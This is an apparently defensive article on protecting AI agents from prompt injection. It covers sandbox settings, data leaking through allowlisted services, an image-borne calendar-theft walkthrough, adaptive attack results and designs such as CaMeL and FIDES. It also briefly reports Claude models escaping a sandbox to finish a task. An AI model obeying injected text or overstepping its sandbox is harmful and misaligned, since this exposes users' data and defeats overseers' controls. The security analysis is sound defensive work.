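| Virtual machine | The agent runs on a simulated computer with its own kernel | The software that runs the simulation, and connected folders |

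The type of sandbox matters most when an attacker's code exploits a flaw in the kernel. Operating-system rules and ordinary containers share the computer's kernel, so one such flaw can expose the whole computer. NVIDIA therefore recommends a virtual machine where possible and ranks gVisor between virtual machines and the shared-kernel types. It says the extra running time is often modest compared with the time the model takes.

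For most hidden instructions, though, a sandbox's settings probably matter more than its type. If a virtual machine has an open network connection and contains the user's whole home folder, an injected command could send those files to an attacker. Simple operating-system rules with tight limits would protect that user better.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three ways to isolate code for three groups of users. The claude.ai chatbot runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers, while Claude Code can use operating-system rules on a developer's own machine. Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, because its users often can't judge a shell command and need limits that hold without their help. However, employers' security software can't see inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic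 acknowledges that this isn't equivalent to live monitoring.

### The case for a sandbox

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even if nobody notices the attack and no model detects it, and the limits are the same whether the instruction came from an image, a PDF or a recording. Previews and approval prompts work only if a person recognises the attack, and automated approval depends on a model detecting it.

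In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent the colleague's cloud login details to an outside address. Because the request came from the user, Anthropic's checks on the model had nothing unusual to detect. The company concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this. The same limits would block the same command if it came from a file instead of the user.

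A sandbox also lets the agent run commands within set limits without asking permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, a developer who used to face 50 prompts would face eight, and might read each one. The figure measures interruptions rather than attacks prevented, but people who are interrupted less also have less reason to turn the sandbox off.

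### What the products do by default

These benefits depend on the sandbox being on. The table compares Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, Anthropic's sandboxing guide for Claude Code and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which covers Codex:

| | Gemini CLI (August 2026) | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | No | Yes |
| Where can commands write once it is on? | Mainly the project folder (macOS default) | Project folder and a temporary folder | Project folder and temporary folders |
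| Can commands use the network once it is on? | Yes (macOS default) | Only approved addresses | No |

Gemini CLI still runs without a sandbox unless the user chooses one, as it did when Tracebit pointed this out in 2025. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* quotes Google's reply, which SecurityBrief Asia dates to 25 July. Google said that its security model was "centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing" through Docker, Podman and Seatbelt, and that anyone who chose not to use a sandbox would see a permanent red warning.

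The sandboxes Google listed are real, and a red warning is better than none. But most users would have to find sandboxing in the settings and turn it on, and someone who has never opened the settings hasn't chosen to go without it. That makes it hard to say that the security model centres on sandboxing.

Gemini CLI now also has tool-level sandboxing, which isolates individual tools instead of the whole program. The configuration reference lists it as off by default, though Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* could suggest otherwise because it explains how to turn the feature off.

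Turning on the main sandbox may not be enough either, because its default macOS profile restricts writing but leaves most files readable and the network open. A hijacked command could still read a private document and send it over the network. Google offers stricter profiles that limit reading and route connections through a proxy. The configuration reference lists a general setting for network access, which is off by default, so users should test what their own set-up blocks.

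Lyalin and Mullen (2026), in *An important update*, announced that Google was moving from Gemini CLI to a successor, Antigravity CLI. Gemini CLI stopped serving free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June. Organisations with a licence and people with paid API keys kept access, according to FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026). Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows the setting "Sandbox Mode off", which suggests that the successor's sandbox is also off by default.

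Claude Code's sandbox has stricter network limits than Gemini CLI's macOS default, but commands can still run outside it. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but not if a rule already lets that command skip prompts. Many users have written such rules, probably without expecting them to affect the sandbox. Users can turn off both the retries and the automatic fallback to running without the sandbox.

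Codex has the safest defaults of the three. Its commands have no network access, and its web search returns stored results from OpenAI's index instead of live pages, which reduces exposure to newly planted instructions. OpenAI still advises users to treat those results as untrusted.

### Why files and network both need limits

NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers three controls mandatory:

1. Block network access except to known, safe addresses. This makes it harder for an attacker to steal data or control the machine remotely.
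2. Block writing outside the workspace, the folder the agent is working in. Some files elsewhere run automatically, for example when the user opens a terminal, so an attacker who changes one can run code outside the sandbox.
3. Block changes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace. These files can start programs that the sandbox doesn't cover.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. With only file limits, an agent could send out any private file it is allowed to read. With only network limits, it could change a startup file so that the user later runs the attacker's code with full network access.

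By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain login details, so the sandbox relies heavily on its network limit. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't make it mandatory. Leaving this optional seems too lenient for a computer that holds valuable secrets, since one mistake in the network allowlist could expose them all.

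Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is safer still. NVIDIA suggests giving the agent short-lived credentials for the current task only. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of the real password or key. The proxy inserts the real value when the command contacts an approved address, so the command can log in without holding the secret.

NVIDIA also recommends that the software never remember an approval to cross the sandbox's limits, because an attacker could exploit it later. Claude Code goes against this advice by offering to remember a new network address for future sessions. Asking every time would bring back the constant prompts that sandboxes are meant to reduce, so NVIDIA suggests a short allowlist of addresses that people need for ordinary work, with prompts only for the rest.

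### Approved addresses can carry data out

An allowlist controls where a connection goes, but usually not what the agent does there. A developer may allow GitHub so the agent can download code, but GitHub also accepts uploads, including to strangers' accounts. Even a request to download a page can carry stolen text in the web address.

A sandbox that allows connections only to approved servers can still let data out through them. Anthropic's Cowork had this problem because it must contact Anthropic's own servers to work. An outside researcher reported that injected instructions could make Cowork send a user's files through that approved connection to an account the attacker controlled, even though the allowlist worked as intended. Anthropic now checks both where each request is going and whether it belongs to the user's own session.

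The Cowork case shows that Anthropic's 2025 claim that sandboxing "ensures that even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated" was too strong. Anthropic now advises treating every allowed address as permission to use everything available there, which is a much better way to judge an allowlist.

By default, Claude Code's proxy can't inspect the contents of encrypted connections. It relies on the address the program gives, and Anthropic warns that programs can disguise the true destination. Companies that need more certainty can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, though that proxy will handle a lot of private data.

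OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the short allowlist the company uses for its own work. The policy allows expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This leaves fewer ways out of the sandbox, but each allowed service still needs its own limits on uploads and accounts.

### The calendar theft inside a sandbox

Suppose the user in the Trail of Bits demonstration had run Gemini CLI in a sandbox with strict file limits and a short network allowlist that included Zapier.

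1. The user uploads the image. The sandbox lets the agent read it, because the user has supplied it.
2. The software shrinks the image and the model reads the hidden instruction. File and network limits don't affect how the model interprets what it reads.
3. The model asks Zapier for the calendar entries. The sandbox allows the connection, since the user's legitimate calendar tasks need it too.
4. Zapier gets the entries from Google, using access that the user granted earlier. This happens outside the user's computer, where the sandbox has no control.
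5. The model asks Zapier to email the entries to the attacker. The user's computer again contacts only Zapier and never connects to the attacker.

The theft succeeds without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. If the image had told the agent to upload private files with a shell command, the sandbox could have blocked the connection. So the sandbox would limit the damage to what the connected services allow, which here includes reading the calendar and sending email.

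Claude Code's built-in sandbox would not check the request to Zapier, because it covers only shell commands, not MCP servers. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes ways to put the whole program inside a sandbox, including any MCP servers on the same computer. But an online service such as Zapier would still run on its own machines, outside that sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* therefore advises developers to set network limits according to where each tool connection runs.

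A sandbox could make the theft easier if people removed approval prompts because of it. Docker's *Gemini* describes a ready-made sandbox that runs Gemini CLI without approval prompts by default. The sandbox ignores the user's personal settings, so it would not load a Zapier connection stored there. It could still load a connection from the project's own settings, and then nobody would have to approve the email.

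Any of three further limits could stop the calendar theft:

- **No email tool.** The user could disconnect Zapier before opening a stranger's file, or hide its email tool with Gemini CLI's `excludeTools` setting. The model might still read the calendar but couldn't email it. The user would also have to hide any other tool that can send data out, such as one that invites guests to an event.
- **A restricted recipient.** Gemini CLI can run a developer's own check before each tool call. The check could reject any email to an address that isn't on a list, including addresses in the copy fields. Users could still email their colleagues.
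- **A required approval.** Gemini CLI can demand confirmation for particular tools. The user should also turn off the trust setting for Zapier. This limit still depends on the user refusing.

Restricting who the agent can email seems the best choice for a user who needs email, because it doesn't rely on the user paying attention. Hiding the email tool is simpler if the user doesn't need it.

A small naming mistake can undo these limits. Google warns that Gemini CLI can misread a server name that contains an underscore, such as `my_zapier`, and that its security rules may then fail silently. Users should test a new rule by asking the agent to do something the rule forbids, such as emailing a spare address that isn't on the list.

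Investigators may also struggle to spot the theft afterwards. Anthropic notes that the log of a hijacked agent shows only a successful, authorised request.

Some harm involves no theft. For example, a hidden note in a CV can bias a recommendation even when a sandbox limits the agent's file and network access. NVIDIA's guidance doesn't cover manipulated answers of this kind and leaves users responsible for checking them.

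### Files that matter later

An agent usually needs permission to change files in its workspace, and those files remain when the session ends. If an injected instruction adds malicious code to a project, the code may do nothing harmful inside the sandbox, but the developer might later run the project outside it or publish it to customers. The shared cache in the Cline attack created a similar risk.

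Configuration files are more dangerous, as the Downloads attack on Codex showed. A changed file could add a tool server or loosen the permission rules, and the change could take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch.

For this reason, NVIDIA says that only the user should be able to change these files, by editing them directly, and that the agent shouldn't be able to even with approval. Codex makes several configuration folders in the workspace read-only. Claude Code's sandbox protects a longer list of files, and users can't exempt one without turning off file isolation. However, Claude Code's file-editing tools follow permission rules instead of the sandbox.

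Memory files, which carry information from one session to the next, create a similar risk. An injected instruction saved there reaches the model every time the agent starts. The agent needs to update these files to remember anything useful, so making them read-only would defeat their purpose.

NVIDIA recommends deleting and rebuilding sandboxes regularly, which removes leftover programs and secrets. Rebuilding doesn't help with files the user keeps, so Anthropic advises people to review the folders an agent could write to after it has worked unattended. They can check code by comparing it with the version from before the session.

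### When the sandbox itself fails

Sandboxes can also have flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code vulnerabilities that let code from a project run before the user had agreed to trust it. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before loading the project's settings. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

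In Anthropic's experience, widely used components such as gVisor and virtual-machine software have held up, while the company's own additions, including its allowlist proxy for Cowork, have failed. This is one company's record, but it makes sense because the common components have faced many more years of attacks. Developers building a sandbox should therefore use established software for the isolation and test mainly the parts they add, particularly the proxy and the code that loads settings.

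## Can models be trained to ignore instructions in files?

Training has made models much harder to hijack, but they still aren't reliable against an attacker who can keep improving the attack. In tests from September 2026, fewer than one in a thousand attempts to hijack Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded while it operated a computer through the screen. On coding tasks, a stronger attacker succeeded in more than half of its attempts.

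### Ranking, marking and detecting

Developers train a model to rank its user's instructions above text it reads by showing it examples where the two conflict. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward last month's messages to a stranger, and the developer rewards the model for writing the summary and ignoring the instruction. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate effective injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini further on them. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one such attacker, a model that suggests an injection, receives a score for how likely it is to work, and revises it. OpenAI has a similar attacker called GPT-Red.

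Agents have to follow some instructions in files, because people ask them to fill in forms and to install software using its documentation. Training has to teach the model which instructions serve the user's request, but an attacker can disguise a malicious one as part of the task. The AI Now Institute did this by presenting a harmful program as a routine security tool.

Marking untrusted text changes the input instead of the model. The simplest version puts the text between tags, such as `<email>` and `</email>`, and tells the model that nothing between them is a command. An attacker can type `</email>` into the message to make the rest look as if it came from outside the email, so the software should remove such tags or use unpredictable ones. Microsoft's method, spotlighting, can also mark every word, for example by replacing spaces with an unusual character, so "send the file" becomes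 "send^the^file". According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Gemini also uses "security thought reinforcement", which adds reminders to stay on the user's task.

The third method uses a second model to check content for injections before the agent acts on it. The detector can mistake an article that quotes an attack for a real one. Even a small error rate matters when attacks are rare. If one file in 10,000 contains an injection and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack. A list of forbidden phrases is weaker still. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

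### Twelve defences that failed

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 such defences against adaptive attackers. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own safety rules.

| Type of defence | Defences tested |
|---|---|
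| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON |

The researchers attacked in four ways. In the first, they used the model's internal parameters to calculate which changes to the text would help the attack. In the second, they trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. In the third, they had a model write many variants of an attack, kept the best and revised them. The fourth was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

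Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the human contestants beat every defence they faced. One of the defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON attributes them to the file. An automated attack beat MELON 76% of the time, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

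These figures show that the original near-zero rates were little evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed. They don't mean that an ordinary malicious email would succeed 90% of the time, because the researchers could try repeatedly with plenty of feedback, which a criminal writing to a stranger's agent usually can't.

### The latest figures

Anthropic cites that paper in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, where it warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore reports several kinds of test. The results below are without the company's special safeguards against injection:

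| Task for Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | How the attacker prepared | Success per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | Up to 15 | Used attacks from contests against other models | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Operating a screen | 200 | Trained on the test scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | Developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
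| Coding, older attacker | 200 | Trained on the test scenarios | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, newer attacker | 200 | Trained for longer on the same scenarios | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

The tests with trained attackers, which Anthropic calls adaptive, are only partly so. Gray Swan, the security company that built the attackers, trained the older coding attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

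The test of mixed tasks, which covers coding, tool use and operating a screen, allows the best comparison between companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies, using 1,804 public-contest attacks that worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most other companies' models. Anthropic (2026) later reported 1.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.1% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. The comparison is imperfect because some companies' public services may include extra safeguards.

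OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 are harder to compare because they are averages per attempt, which don't show how many scenarios a persistent attacker could break. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the Sol version. The rate was 3.77% for injections in files, web pages and other material, which is the relevant figure for an agent that reads untrusted files. In the Trajectory Labs tests of Codex, the same model's rate with full access was about five times as high.

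The figures for Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 may not apply to newer models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A model's score can also change a lot when the model hasn't changed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded at a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure is 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 system card, which covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, although the testing conditions had also changed somewhat. The jump is far bigger in the coding tests, where the older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and the newer one in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the newer attacker a stress test, since real attackers can't normally train on the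 exact task they will face. That is reasonable, but the 2.68% clearly reflected the older attacker's limits more than Opus 5's.

Fable 5.1's coding results also partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's software passes it requests that look like hacking. In the test with the newer attacker, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. Those attacks still matter to users, who are exposed to whichever model answers. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the software had diverted about 64% of the requests, probably including many of the most dangerous ones, so the test can't show whether Fable 5.1 would have resisted those.

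Detection helped in the same test, but mostly by forcing the attacker to make more attempts. Anthropic's detectors cut the success rate per attempt from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded fell only from 38 to 36.

The browsing results were much better. With auto mode, which adds both the detectors and a check on tool calls, none of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Anthropic says an attacker would have to defeat the two layers independently. That may be too optimistic, because an instruction that looks like a normal part of the user's task could get past both. The attacks also came from tests on an older model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that a lack of observed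 failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same applies here.

### When the instruction arrives as pixels

Marking works less well on images. Software can put tags around a picture but can't easily mark each word inside it. A screenshot may also combine the user's document, the browser's buttons and a stranger's advertisement. A detector that reads only text will miss words in a picture unless other software extracts them first.

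Agents that operate a screen pose a further problem for training, because they are supposed to act on what the screen displays. A fake "click here to continue" box looks much like the real ones the agent has to click to finish its work.

Some of the figures fit this explanation. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers allowed 15 attempts against Haiku 5.5 had a 24.4% chance of success on screen-based tasks, 4.0% on tool use and 0.2% on coding. Fable 5.1 was also most vulnerable on screen-based tasks, at 4.1%. But the trained attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 far less often on the screen (0.07%) than on code (9.26%). Neither test isolates the effect of pixels, because the tasks and attacks differed as well as the format. Isolating it would require giving a model the same instruction once as text and once as an image.

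The benchmark also uses attacks that people devised in contests. Its results provide little evidence about the image patches that Aichberger and colleagues made, which contain no words to mark or detect. A model can notice a readable instruction without obeying it, as Gemini usually did with Zhao and colleagues' hidden commands.

### How low is low enough?

A 1% success rate is still risky if the attacker can try many times. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts for the same chance.

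In practice, repeated attacks aren't independent. A model that ignores an email today will probably ignore the same email tomorrow, and some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

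The older coding attacker's successes against Claude Sonnet 5 were also concentrated in a few scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and broke seven of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have broken about 18.

The simple calculation therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who repeats similar attempts. It can also understate the danger, because attackers learn from their failures. And if thousands of people use the same agent, an email that works against one copy is likely to work against many others.

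Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. This is a good argument for a company's private agent. It is weaker for a product anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on their own account and send the victim only the version that worked. The provider might still notice the practice runs, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls for a similar reason.

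### Can anyone solve it completely?

In the NCSC article, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, doubts all three methods because they try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. Databases have a proper fix for the equivalent flaw, but there is a good chance language models never will.

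David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special powers on the outsider's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says a language model may be the wrong choice if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. His argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a better future design.

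OpenAI similarly admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic doesn't claim to have solved it either. In the Fable 5.1 system card, it calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities and says it is still strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

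Very fast progress is a reason for optimism. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. By September, attackers who made 200 attempts per scenario against Fable 5.1 succeeded in only 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14%, though the attackers may not have been the same. Some remaining risk may be acceptable, since companies still use email even though people fall for fraudulent messages.

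For one person with an ordinary workload, the remaining risk could be small. Suppose an agent reads 50 files a day from strangers, one file in 10,000 contains an injection, and 1% of the injections work. An injection would hijack the agent about once every 55 years. But a provider with a million such users would see about 50 successful attacks a day, and more if criminals found the attacks profitable and sent more of them.

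Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what the agent can do. Many people can tolerate an occasional distorted summary of a public web page. The same rate of successful attacks is much harder to justify for an agent that can transfer money or publish software, so developers of those agents should assume the model will sometimes be fooled and design the rest of the system accordingly.

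## Can an agent be designed so that a malicious file does little harm?

If the user's request determines what the agent has to do, the agent can be designed so that a malicious file does little harm. With such a design, a hijacked model can still return a wrong date or a misleading summary, but it can't add a step to the task or choose who receives an email. These designs work less well for people who want an agent to open a document and follow whatever instructions it contains. They also worked poorly for agents that operate a screen, although a system from October 2026 did much better.

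### Assume that the model will be fooled

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they run on current language models. It therefore assumes that some injections will work, and proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This rule covers the agent's answers as well as its tool calls, because a link in a summary can carry private data in its address.

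Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the principle into a checklist. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The attack fails if the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, has no access to real private data, or can write only to trusted recipients. An agent can also change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could research a question on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

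The Gemini CLI demonstration had all three properties, so the rule would have flagged it. A harder case is an agent that pays suppliers' invoices overnight. It has to read files from outsiders, access the company's bank account and send money. The rule requires supervision, but nobody is awake to supervise, and a bookkeeper who gets 200 approval requests in the morning will soon stop reading them. Meta admits that background agents are hard to fit into the rule and is researching automated supervision.

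The rule is useful because anyone can apply it in a minute, though a developer can miscount the properties by overlooking an indirect route such as Cline's shared cache. It shows that the invoice agent is dangerous but doesn't explain how to build a safer one. To do that, the developer has to separate the part that reads the invoice from the part that decides where the money goes.

### Six ways to divide the work

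Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, and each gives up some flexibility.

In the action-selector pattern, the model only matches the user's request to an action on a fixed list. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. The model never receives the results of its actions, so text in a file can't influence it. But the developer has to think of every useful action beforehand, and the agent can't summarise a document or search by meaning.

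In a plan-then-execute design, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and the software runs only those calls. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can change the text of the email. The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan when it learns something unexpected. And if the plan permits commands for finding and moving files without specifying which files, an injection could still make the agent move private ones to a public network drive.

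The map-reduce pattern suits tasks with many similar files. A separate copy of the model reads each file and returns a tightly limited answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. Software or another model then acts on the answers without reading the files. If the files were CVs, a hidden note in one could raise that applicant's score but couldn't lower anyone else's. The pattern works only if the task splits into independent pieces and somebody chooses the criteria in advance.

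The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model that plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable. The privileged model can write "send this to $VAR" without learning what the variable contains, and ordinary software fills in the value. The privileged model therefore can't react to anything unexpected in the text. An attacker can still control the variable's value, so if it holds the recipient's address for an email, the attacker can have the email sent to themselves.

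In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program, with loops and conditions, before any untrusted data arrives. The program can handle more complicated tasks than a list of steps, but values from a file can still end up in the wrong place.

Context minimisation deals mainly with malicious text in the user's own prompt, which users sometimes paste in from a website without noticing it. For example, the software turns a customer's question about car prices into a database query, then deletes the question before the model writes its reply. This removes any instruction in the question to offer a huge discount, but it also removes details that would have made the reply more helpful.

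Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and building agents for particular applications. Their email and calendar assistant can use three of the six patterns with little loss, because an incoming email should rarely decide which steps the assistant takes. The loss is much greater for their coding agent. In the safest version, it receives only a strictly formatted description of outside code, with method names of perhaps 30 characters at most, and can't read the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

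### How CaMeL keeps track of data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) implements code-then-execute and also records where each value came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the new caterer's address in their inbox and send the caterer Friday's guest list.

1. The privileged model receives the request and nothing else. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python: search the inbox, extract the address, open the guest list, send it. No email can influence this program, because the model hasn't read any.
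2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the emails.
3. The interpreter passes the emails to the quarantined model, which has no tools and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source. The address came from an email by an outsider, and the guest list came from the user's private files. Anything the program computes from these values inherits their labels.
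5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. One policy might let private files go only to addresses that the user typed or saved as contacts. The caterer's address fails that check, so the software blocks the email or asks the user about it.

The last step protects the user if an attacker sent a fake email from "the new caterer". It also interrupts the user when the caterer is real, because the labels are the same in both cases.

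*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes these checks as a complement to a sandbox, which can't trace where the contents of a permitted email came from. But the checks work only if someone has written the policies. Without policies, according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL still uses two models but doesn't check the flow of data. The fake caterer would then receive the guest list.

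*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences against an attacker that revised its injections according to which ones worked. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence did. Rewording an injection does little against CaMeL, because its checks depend on where data came from and not on how it reads. Ma and colleagues add that this holds only if the policies are correct.

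Agents also have to preserve labels when they pass work to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested teams of agents on 949 attack cases per model. Protecting each agent separately brought the attack success rate close to zero, and every attack that still worked exploited the handover between agents. Extending CaMeL across the handovers stopped those too. The attacks may have been rather weak, though, since none worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL.

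### Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL's planner writes its whole program at the start. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner choose one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides that data in variables and shows the planner the rest.

Each value has two labels, one recording whether it is trusted and the other recording who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla. One policy blocks consequential actions that untrusted data has influenced, and a second blocks messages to people who may not read the contents. Developers can make the first policy more precise, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message.

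FIDES can also handle some tasks in which the next step depends on a file. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. An isolated model reads the emails and gives the planner only a yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the meeting's details into a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker could add a fake meeting to the calendar, but couldn't make the planner do something else.

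Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with GPT-4o as the model. The task columns show how often the agent finished the user's task when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
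| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy checks. But average task completion falls from about 84% with an unprotected agent to 50% with FIDES, a drop most users would find hard to accept. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, narrowed the gap. It completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o, mainly because it made fewer mistakes with the variables. Both models are now old, so a current one might do better.

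The zeros in the last column exclude cases that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks but that broke no policy, including attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions. The checks prevented forbidden actions, but the attacker could still have written some of the text the user received. An outsider who can watch the agent's actions might also learn a little from them. If the agent replies only when a private document mentions a merger, a reply reveals the mention.

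### The calendar agent, redesigned

The calendar theft worked because one model read the image and also controlled the tools. Suppose a developer rebuilds that agent with these methods. The user photographs a poster for a talk and types, "Add this to my calendar and send the details to Priya." The privileged model, which never receives the photograph, writes:

```
event = read_image(photo, fields=[date, start, end, title, place])
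calendar.add(event)
email.send(to=contacts["Priya"], body=event)
```

The model that reads the photograph has no tools or calendar access and may return only the five fields. The software rejects anything in the date field that isn't a date, cuts the title and place to 60 characters each, and removes links and invisible characters. It labels all five values as coming from the image. The policy allows these values in the event and the body of the email, but never as a recipient, a guest or a web address.

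If the poster hides a command that appears only after downscaling, the quarantined model may well obey it. It can't do much, as the table shows:

| What the image tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Send the user's calendar to the attacker | Fails, because the program never reads existing entries and the recipient is already fixed |
| Add the attacker as a guest | Fails, because the guest list can't contain a value from the image |
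| Run a command or open a website | Fails, because the program has no such step |
| Give a false date or place | Works unless the user notices |
| Put a misleading sentence in the title | Works, and Priya receives it too |
| Leave an instruction in the title for an agent that reads the calendar later | Works if that agent treats calendar entries as trusted |

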